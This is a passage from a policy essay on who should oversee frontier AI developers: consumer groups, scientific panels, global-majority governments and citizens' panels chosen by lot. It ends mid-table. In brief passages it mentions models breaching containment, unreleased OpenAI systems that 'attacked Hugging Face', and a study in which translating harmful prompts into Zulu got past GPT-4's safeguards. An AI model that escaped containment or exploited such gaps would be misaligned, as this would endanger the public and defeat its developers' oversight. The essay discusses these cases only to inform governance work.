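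By then OpenAI had halted the campaign. In February Encode AI, which later helped organise the AI employees' letter, welcomed that decision in a joint statement with the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026). But OpenAI still legally controlled the initiative and had $10 million in the campaign committee. Adam Billen of Encode AI told Decrypt that the company was using the initiative as a threat, because it could go back to the voters if legislators displeased it.

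The legislature passed a law of its own, Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI (2026) had urged Newsom to sign the bill, praising its age checks, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising, all of which had counterparts in the joint measure.

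### Whether OpenAI could choose its partner

Common Sense's founder, James Steyer, defended the partnership by saying that his organisation had written the measure and that working together was better than confusing voters with two competing measures. He also promised to pursue "every avenue", including the legislature.

The defence of the compromise is better than the critics allowed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Common Sense valued its own measure at 10 points and the joint one at 7. If its own had a 50 per cent chance of passing against a well-funded rival and the joint one had an 80 per cent chance, the compromise was worth 5.6 points and fighting on was worth 5. But a group that cared most about families' right to sue might have valued the joint measure at only 4, making the compromise worth 3.2 and fighting on the better choice. Both positions are reasonable, but only Common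 Sense's was represented in the negotiations.

Common Sense could bargain with OpenAI because it had a rival measure, although the two had also announced a partnership on AI guidance for families in 2024. Common Sense lost most of that bargaining power once it made the deal. OpenAI controlled the joint initiative and paid for the campaign. According to an encyclopaedia entry on the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, the committee that took over the effort, early emails seeking support from child-safety groups reportedly did not mention OpenAI's involvement.

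The excluded groups could still contest the arrangement because OpenAI needed public support to win a vote and the legislature could act without OpenAI's permission. Rivals to an embedded evaluator have neither advantage. It is less certain how much the critics gained in California. SB 1119 resembles the joint measure in many respects, but it leaves companies open to liability, and legislators can amend it like any other law.

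### What consumer groups could do with a seat

Consumer groups cover more subjects than most candidates for a seat. The same organisation may deal with car seats, loans and chatbots, and its staff know how companies behave when a recall would be expensive. Their mandate to speak for the public is weaker. Common Sense says that its resources reach more than 150 million users, but a parent who looks up a film's age rating has not endorsed a policy on chatbots. Consumer Reports has let subscribers elect directors, which is more than most AI nonprofits offer, but subscribers do not vote on its policies. Those who disagree with a policy can cancel, but they also lose access to the product ratings.

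Consumer groups also have little capacity to test frontier models. A group can pose as a 14-year-old and talk to a released chatbot, but it can hold only a limited number of conversations. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who holds 200 conversations has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. If a million teenagers each had one conversation a day, the same fault would produce 1,000 harmful replies daily, which the developer could look for in its own records. Few if any consumer groups have the biologists, security researchers and pre-release access they would need to judge whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

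A right to start an investigation would suit consumer groups better than a role in testing. Britain already gives them this right under the Enterprise Act 2002, which lets bodies designated by a minister, including Which? and Citizens Advice, file a "super-complaint" about a market. The competition authority must then publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Citizens Advice used this power in 2005 against the sale of payment protection insurance. A similar right in the United States could require the FTC to respond to a group that had collected evidence of a chatbot harming children, though the group would still need the developer's incident records to find the rarer faults.

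## Scientific panels on AI risk

Governments have turned to panels of scientists for technical judgement that consumer groups can rarely supply, partly because scientists seem impartial. Finlay (2026), who heads the industry-founded Partnership on AI, argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that independent science can give countries a common basis for rules because anyone can test and challenge its findings. According to a United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's new AI panel, told reporters in July 2026 that the panel's first report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it prescribes no policy.

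### Three panels and their powers

The oldest of the three main panels produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. The British government commissioned the report and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition in February. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began work the same month, and the European Commission appointed its scientific panel in June, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

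| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Britain chose the chair; 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser | The UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| Size | More than 30 writers and 32 advisers | 40 members, for three years | Up to 60 members, for two years |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule in the report's account of its process | Members must disclose them | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declarations |
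| Regional balance | One adviser for each nominating country | At most two members of any nationality | One to three members from each European country where possible; four fifths European |
| Claims on companies | Can invite comments on a draft | No power to demand anything | Can ask the Commission to demand information |
| Role | Summarises evidence | Summarises evidence | Advises the regulator and can raise alerts |

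None of the three can stop a release. The Safety Report's writers have full discretion over its contents, and the governments' nominees give "technical feedback only". Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft that dealt with their own products. About 30 organisations that the report lists as civil society also reviewed the draft. They include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, but no unions or consumer groups.

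The EU panel has the most influence over a developer. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a member in charge of a task can request a company's documents if a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) agrees. A majority (31 members) can send a formal alert about a dangerous model to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office processes requests and alerts within two weeks and can turn them down. If it grants a request for documents, only the member in charge and the contributors to the task may see them.

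The Commission also appoints the members, helps run their secretariat and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules on independence. The panel can therefore press the regulator but cannot bypass it. So far the two have worked together. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes how the panel contributed questions when the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. The AI Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment and for the changes they had made since.

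### How governments chose the UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN panel in August 2025. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for their expertise, balanced by region and sex. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked 19 women and 21 men.

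The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists the United States and Paraguay as opposed, and Tunisia and Ukraine as abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Daily Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

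The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" AI, although the resolution gives the panel no regulatory power. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because he is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that develops AI models. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such interests but does not say which ones should disqualify them. Britain voted for the list of members and asked them to publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

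The UN panel has a broader authorisation than any other candidate for a seat because 117 governments voted for it, though some of those governments never face a free election. The United States, home to most of the frontier developers, voted against it, so the panel lacks authorisation where it would be most useful. The United States is also not on the list of countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report.

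Funding is another possible weakness. The resolution encourages companies, foundations and governments to make voluntary contributions to the panel's work. These contributions must be made publicly, so a journalist could notice if an AI developer became a large donor, but the resolution does not limit how much one donor may give.

### What the AI panels took from the climate panel

People often describe these bodies as an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. IPCC scientists write long chapters summarising the research, and outside experts and governments review the drafts. Delegates from the member governments must then reach consensus on each sentence of the short summary for policymakers. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments also accept the full chapters, but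 do not edit them line by line.

This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute findings that its own delegates have approved, but it also lets governments remove material they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut a summary's figures on emissions by groups of richer and poorer countries, because the grouping might have affected who had to pay for reducing emissions. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. Approval also doesn't bind a government permanently. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC.

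The UN's AI panel copied the IPCC's worldwide membership and its rule that findings should inform policy without prescribing it. It left out the IPCC's government approval, and the UN says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments choose the members and then discuss the report at an annual dialogue, first held in Geneva in July 2026. The Safety Report took the IPCC's method of summarising existing research. Governments nominate advisers to it but do not approve the text. The EU panel took very little from the IPCC and more closely resembles the committees of outside doctors who advise a drug regulator.

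Leaving out government approval was probably wise for the UN panel. Its members wrote their first report in about six weeks, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. With an approval stage, the American delegation could have blocked any sentence about frontier models. But a government can more easily ignore a report it never approved.

Scientists on a panel have to bargain with one another to reach agreement, even when no diplomats are involved. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called its contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A government planning for the worst case would want to know about a danger even if only eight of the 40 members took it seriously.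 The panel's mandate includes recording disagreements as well as consensus, so it could publish such minority views.

### Two experts and a 1 per cent chance

The IPCC can estimate how much coral will die if the world warms by 1.5 °C and how much more will die at 2 °C. But how much coral governments should save depends on what people are willing to give up and whose losses count most, and climatologists have no special authority on either question.

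AI panels face the same limit. Suppose two experts are advising a government on whether to release a model that would speed up medical research. They agree that releasing it would save 20,000 patients but carry a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is therefore 10,000, half the number of lives saved. The first expert says the government should allow the release because it would save more people than it can be expected to kill.

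The second expert accepts every figure but would refuse the gamble. She says that the million people never agreed to it and that a society that loses so many at once may not recover. She would accept a chance of one in 100,000. The two experts agree about the model, so more research on it could not settle their argument.

Research can sometimes make the disagreement matter less. If a year's work on safeguards would cut the risk to 0.2 per cent, expected deaths would fall by 8,000, from 10,000 to 2,000. If 5,000 patients would die because of the delay, the first expert would also want to wait. Experts can also correct a misleading framing. A 1 per cent risk may sound tolerable for one model, but ten releases, each with the same independent risk, would carry a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

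Other industries have had to choose an acceptable probability of disaster. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, aims for less than a one in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. Engineers estimate whether a reactor meets that goal, but the regulator had to choose it. California's SB 53 defines how much harm counts as an AI catastrophe but sets no acceptable probability for one. In 2026, some people proposed a board of leading technical experts, which would have to choose that probability itself if it could halt a release.

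Separating the two jobs is harder in practice than in the example. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep values out of their findings, because how much evidence they demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. This works well for a dice game or a much-tested vaccine, but for a disaster that has never happened, experts have to choose which analogies and laboratory results to trust. Someone who fears missing a real danger will choose differently from someone who fears a false alarm.

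A panel's choice of subjects also reflects values. The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving the rest to other assessments such as the UN panel's. That division of labour is sensible, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will learn much more about engineered pathogens than about hiring tools that discriminate against women. The UN panel covers human rights and children's safety, but the resolution that established it excludes military AI.

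### Where AI scientists work

Climate scientists mostly work for universities and public institutes, while AI scientists are much more likely to work for the companies they would have to judge. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in the journal *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, compared with 11 per cent in 2010. A professor who wants to study such models often needs a company's computers, money or permission.

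Five of the UN panel's 40 members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce or Sberbank, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Six others founded or run technology businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. So 11 members, more than a quarter, have a present or past stake in the industry. The five employees can't outvote the other 35 members, and no company can have more than two people on the panel. But when a panel works by consensus, a determined minority has more influence than it would in a vote.

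The EU's rule would almost certainly exclude all five employees, but it has gaps. It applies only during a member's term, so it does not bar someone who left a developer the month before joining. It also covers a provider's contracts with the expert but not with the expert's employer. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and his colleague Charlotte Stix. Apollo has an agreement to work inside OpenAI, whose conduct the panel is helping the AI Office to examine. That agreement may also make Hobbhahn and Stix among the best-informed people on the panel. Members must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

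Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panels of scarce expertise, as it would METR, and make them more dependent on a small circle of independent experts who already contribute to more than one panel. At least ten of the 60 EU panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to write, advise on or review the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement among the three panels is therefore weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

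### Yoshua Bengio's double role

Bengio sits on all three, as chair of the Safety Report, co-chair of the UN panel with Ressa, and a member of the EU panel. He is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

At the UN panel's briefing on 1 July 2026, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check models before release. Bengio answered that if it made recommendations, its work "would become very politicized". On 23 September, he made recommendations himself in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asking governments to license frontier AI, require liability insurance, and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe before training it.

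Bengio went further on 8 October, when he asked researchers at the leading laboratories, in an open letter, to consider whether they were "pushing humanity towards the brink" (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). Summing up what he, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had told the Security Council, he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". That is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and the first of the two experts above would reject it. The same month, he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

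The main argument against combining these roles comes from Bengio's own answer in July. If recommendations would politicise a panel's evidence, a chair who campaigns for licences may do so too, since few readers will remember which role he was speaking in. The Safety Report gives its chair "ultimate responsibility" for the text, so a government that dislikes its findings on loss of control can now point out that he had already told the companies' staff to leave.

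Bengio also has an interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. In his letter, Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, that LawZero had a plan to raise billions more, and that it lacked time and "people like you". LawZero has no shareholders, but it would find money and staff more easily if governments believed that ordinary frontier models were slipping out of control. A Google DeepMind employee on the UN panel has the opposite incentive.

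The case in Bengio's defence is that he assessed the evidence first and advocated afterwards, much as a doctor finds a tumour and then tells the patient to stop smoking. If the evidence convinced him that the danger was serious, it would be strange to disqualify him for acting on it. A rule against strong opinions would also favour scientists who had none or kept quiet about them. By his own account, Bengio spent years playing down the dangers because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and changing his mind meant criticising his own life's work.

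Other people also worked on the reports. The Safety Report's contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are well known for doubting predictions that AI will soon transform everything. The UN panel's members elected Bengio co-chair, and he could not have published its report without their broad agreement. The United Nations released the co-chairs' personal message separately from the panel's findings. When the Safety Report came out, Bengio told Transformer that the next step was in "policymakers' hands".

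The defence succeeds for the reports already published. Both appeared before the speech and the letter, and readers can check the studies they cite. It is less convincing for future reports, because a chair has to keep the trust of people who disagree with him as well as get the science right. When Rajendra Pachauri chaired the IPCC, for example, his public statements and outside advisory work drew criticism. A 2010 review by the world's science academies warned that straying into advocacy would damage the IPCC's credibility, and the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the following year.

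The EU panel is the most delicate case. On 9 October, the day after Bengio's letter appeared, it held a special meeting about loss of control, and it then helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether or not Bengio wrote any of the questions, either company could object that a panel member runs an organisation trying to recruit its staff. He could answer that objection and continue his campaign by handing the Safety Report to another chair and leaving inquiries into particular developers to the other 59 panel members.

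## People outside the United States

About one person in 24 lives in the United States, the home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People in most countries use those companies' models, and someone can misuse them to attack a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Ohio. But most of the people who check the companies' work are American or European. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are American, Apollo Research started in London, and the regulators with legal powers over frontier developers are mainly in Brussels and a few American states.

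Some people abroad help make the models. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers were employed by a contractor, so a director elected by OpenAI's employees would not represent them.

Being affected by a decision does not automatically give someone a right to take part in it. American interest rates affect borrowers in Peru, but few people think Peruvians should vote at the Federal Reserve. People have a stronger claim to take part when a decision exposes them to serious harm that their own government cannot prevent. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business urges companies to think of such people as "rights-holders" rather than "stakeholders". A company that chooses which stakeholders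 to consult may leave out people whose rights its model will violate.

### What the "Centering Human Rights" letter adds

The 84 signatories of the October 2026 letter *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* came mainly from the "global majority", a term for the regions outside the West where most people live. According to Pielemeier, they ask everyone involved in AI to begin "inclusive, coordinated, and rights-centered efforts" to improve transparency, oversight and accountability. They also argue that assessments work better when civil society, academics and technical experts help companies develop the framework for them. The signatories would then help decide what to test for, which matters more than commenting on the results.

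Of the four letters that Pielemeier compares, only this one links the race between developers to inequality and to weak regulators in many countries. An evaluator could have every right in the other three letters and still never examine how a model treats people in a country that has nobody of its own who can check.

In May, the two organisations behind the letter had made more specific requests in a submission to the United Nations (CCG and GNI, 2026). They wanted work on AI safety to go beyond nuclear and biological risks, give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, and draw on the experience of vulnerable people, including the women who label data for low pay. Their practical proposals included shared frameworks for reporting incidents.

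The letter is weaker on who should act. Its request is addressed to everyone, so no particular government or company has a duty to answer it. Like METR, the signatories have no electoral mandate, though they know things about their own countries that METR does not.

### A call without the main AI powers

A month earlier, on 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had made a more definite request in a joint statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region could get expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore a new international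 institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model crossed an agreed threshold.

According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), 21 countries had signed the call by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The American absence matters most, because the signatories cannot order a company in San Francisco to let inspectors examine an unreleased model.

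Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments signed it on 9 November, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. Developers promised to maintain working shutdown mechanisms for their models, even during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help a regulator that can't afford its own tests.

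With the companies involved, the demands became softer. The September call included a demand for mandatory testing, while developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The proposal for an international institution became a promise to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing information would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The declaration also recognised that countries need clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage that crosses borders, but it left them to draft any such law.

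### Two days in Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had a much wider reach than either declaration. It was open to every UN member and to companies, academics and civil society. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before it. Access Now spoke in the session on human rights and asked for the views of the global majority to count alongside those of the leading AI powers (*Oral statement Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Sidgel, the director of a small digital-rights group in Kathmandu, also took part and wrote about it afterwards in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026).

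The dialogue could not decide much. The General Assembly created it as a place to discuss AI, and its main product is a summary by two co-chairs. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had proposed a more ambitious common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure rules. Governments would still have had to enforce it. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

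Outside groups could speak in Geneva, but they had few chances to deal with governments directly. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* also says that women and Indigenous peoples were not well enough represented. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), sent the same month, civil-society groups also asked for meaningful participation in the new AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. A group with three staff cannot follow every forum, so each new one makes it a little harder for small organisations to be heard in any of them.

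Many participants from poorer countries wanted resources at least as much as a say over developers. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for compulsory technology transfer, national control over training data and a global fund to finance AI infrastructure in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). According to the Third World Network, two civil-society coalitions wanted a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use. Low investment helps to explain these priorities. Africa attracted just 3 per cent of the world's investment in data centres in 2024, according to a United Nations transcript of a speech.

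The same speaker said that 118 countries, mainly in the global south, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted the same number of countries that belonged to none of seven leading initiatives. If the speaker's figure comes from that count, it predates the Geneva dialogue and may now be too high.

### Learning to test models at home

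A country can also build its own ability to judge AI, without waiting for a developer or summit to invite it. Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of about 1.2 million people, started to do so on 27 October 2026, when its national standards authority opened an AI safety and standards centre in Mbabane with AICE Africa, which provides AI training and technical help. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the partners plan a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure.

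Local testers can find safety failures that testing in English misses. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach at Brown University sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Fewer than 1 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer in English, compared with 53 per cent when the researchers used an ordinary translation program to put them into Zulu. Zulu is a close relative of siSwati, the main language of Eswatini. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but a tester who works only in English could not tell whether they had fixed this problem.

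The Eswatini centre is a long way from testing a frontier model. It will begin by modernising the standards authority, including with a new AI platform for certification and inspections. It can offer certificates to others only after it has validated its methods, trained staff and arranged accreditation. If AICE Africa sells AI systems to businesses that later seek a certificate, it should have no part in judging them.

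The international network of government AI institutes has much more expertise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to have their institutes work together. The UK government said they would share information about harmful incidents and about models' abilities and risks. When the network first met that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

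The table compares those founding members with the countries that signed the two declarations. It counts Türkiye as Asian and includes the European Commission only in the network's figures.

| Region | Share of world population | Institutes' network, November 2024 | September 2026 call, at launch | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Asia | 59% | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Europe | 9% | 3 | 11 | 5 |
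| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North America | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Oceania | Under 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Latin America is missing from all three. The Asian members in the table do not include China, India or Indonesia, so Asia is less well represented than it appears.

Kenya's membership has had some practical use. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which several of the institutes tested models in ten languages, including Swahili. The Paris declaration calls for the network to make test results easier for countries in other regions to use. That would spread knowledge at little expense, but a country that only receives results still depends on what other countries choose to test.

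### Chinese models and Chinese help

China is in a very different position from Kenya or Peru. It has frontier developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and its government has real power over them. Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, which also enforces political censorship. Chinese citizens cannot vote that regulator out, but their government hardly needs a role in overseeing California developers to control which models they use.

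Other countries face much the same problem with Chinese models as with American ones. A Kenyan business that builds a product on a DeepSeek model has no say over how DeepSeek tested the model, although anyone can download and examine the models DeepSeek publishes.

China also offers help with training. In November 2026 it was preparing an AI talent centre with South Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre*). South Africa may gain skilled people from the centre, but regulators trained by one country's institutions may go easier on that country's companies. Training paid for by Microsoft or a European ministry carries the same risk. Taking help from several rival sources would reduce it.

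### Seats, quotas and closed markets

Giving seats to governments is the simplest way to include people abroad. Governments can pass laws, and in democracies voters can replace them. But a foreign ministry may trade its position on AI safety for a loan or a data centre.

Civil-society groups can raise harms that a government would rather hide, such as police misuse of facial recognition. Participants in the Geneva meetings described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* thought that limits on AI should come from human-rights law and the knowledge of affected communities. But someone has to choose which groups represent Africa's 1.5 billion people, and the groups most likely to be chosen are those whose members speak fluent English and already have contacts in Geneva.

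Regional quotas can apply to either kind of seat, much as the Forest Stewardship Council guarantees its southern members half of each chamber's votes. On a 12-member board, allocating seats by population would give Asia seven, Africa two, Europe, Latin America and North America one each, and Oceania none. Giving each of the six regions two seats would give Oceania's 47 million people as many votes as Asia's 4.8 billion. Under either formula, the same few countries could take their region's seats every time. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign the September call at launch, so a rotation rule would probably be needed too.

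A government doesn't need a seat in overseeing a developer to set market-access rules. It can refuse to let a company sell a model until the company meets its conditions. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. xAI tightened its restrictions, and both countries restored access within a month. Regulators in Britain and California were also investigating, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved on their own.

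This works best for large markets. Suppose a country's safety test costs a developer $4 million a year and the developer earns a profit of $1 million there. The developer will leave, and local people will lose the model. If eight such countries accept one common test, the developer can pay $4 million to keep $8 million in profit, whereas eight separate tests would cost it $32 million and it would leave all eight countries. Eswatini's plan to use international standards therefore makes sense for a small country if its neighbours do the same.

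A more serious limit is that market access covers only what a company sells. It would not have stopped the OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them. To prevent such attacks, people abroad need some influence over testing inside the laboratory, and only a developer or its home government can grant it. Countries could sensibly set their own rules for products, with small countries acting together, and save their bargaining power for securing a share in decisions about unreleased models.

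### Governments that do not speak for their people

Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call. Voters in these countries cannot freely replace their rulers, so the signatures are weak evidence of what people there want from AI.

Elected governments may also have different priorities from their citizens. Brookings reports that governments were the only group in the Geneva consultations to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister who hopes to attract a data centre has a reason to avoid annoying the companies that build them. But people who write to the UN about AI are probably more worried about it than their neighbours are, and a government may be right that voters care more about clinics and jobs. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether governments or the other groups are closer to public opinion.

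This is a reason to give other people seats alongside governments, not to leave governments out. Worker delegates at the ILO can vote against their own governments. Similarly, each region's civil-society networks could choose some members without a government's approval. They would have to be able to choose exiles, because a dictatorship may control every registered group in its country.

### Whether a body of every country would be too slow

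AI summits seem to support the worry that a larger group can agree on less. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement with no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The September call asked for more and had about a quarter as many signatories.

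But the Paris declaration involved only nine governments, and it was weaker than the call. The number of governments was probably not the main obstacle, since the developers also had to agree to the text. A small group can also decide quickly because the countries that would object are absent, but its decisions may then have no effect on those countries.

Speed matters most in an emergency, when an oversight body might have days to respond to a dangerous model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem. Its roughly 180 members meet once a year, and a board of 35 meets several times a year to act for them in between. The outgoing board designates 13 members, mainly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 under regional quotas.

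The IAEA's board can act without unanimity, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The vote came more than three years after the exposure of a secret enrichment plant, because inspections and diplomacy took time even with a small board. An AI body on this model would be too slow to stop a release planned for the following week unless its members had agreed beforehand on what would trigger a halt. The United States would also have to join, because inspectors would need a legal right to enter developers' buildings there.

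## Citizens' panels chosen by lot

A lottery can fill an oversight seat without a government, company or donor choosing who sits in it. Ireland convened a citizens' panel on abortion before its 2018 referendum, and France began one on climate policy the following year. Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for using the method to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

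### How a panel works

Climate Assembly UK, which met for committees of the House of Commons in 2020, followed a typical procedure. The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people offered to take part. A computer drew 110 of them at random, within limits that made the group match the population by age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and level of concern about climate change. Matching on concern prevented activists from being overrepresented. Members received £150 for each weekend, which made it easier for people on low incomes to attend.

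The panel members questioned scientists, economists and campaigners, then talked in small groups. A facilitator at each table made sure quiet people got a turn but took no part in the argument. The members then voted by secret ballot, and the report included the vote counts.

Stanford University's Deliberative Polls measure opinions instead of asking for joint recommendations. The organisers survey a representative sample, let its members discuss the subject and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes one with more than 700 Californians and two control groups, only one of which watched the briefing video, so the organisers could separate the effect of the discussion from that of the video. An ordinary poll records only a first reaction. In five national polls that Hendrix (2026) collects in *Multiple Polls Find Most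 Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls did not measure how many would still think so after a weekend of hearing both sides.

### What 100 people can represent

Suppose half the population wants to ban AI companions for children, and organisers draw a panel of 100 people purely at random. In about 19 draws out of 20, between 40 and 60 members will favour the ban. The panel therefore measures public opinion to within about 10 points. Halving that margin would take 400 people, which would make discussion harder and cost far more.

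A margin of error of 10 points matters little when opinion is lopsided. If 60 per cent of the public favours the ban, the chance that opponents outnumber supporters on the panel is under 2 per cent. If only 52 per cent favours it, that chance is about 31 per cent. A panel's narrow majority is therefore weak evidence of what the public wants, even before deliberation changes any member's mind.

Small groups are more likely to be badly under-represented on a panel of 100 chosen by lot. A group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should get ten members, but it gets four or fewer about 2 per cent of the time. A group that makes up 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of getting none. Organisers can prevent this by reserving places, but they can't do so for every combination of traits. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and nine regions already make 216 combinations, more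 than twice the number of seats. Organisers usually match each trait separately and accept that some combinations, such as young graduates from the north-east, may be missing.

Even with reserved places, ten members can tell the other 90 what a facial-recognition error is like and still lose the vote.

### Who took part in the exercises on AI

Most public consultations on AI have not begun with a lottery. The table leaves out the many small pilots.

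| Exercise | Participants | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
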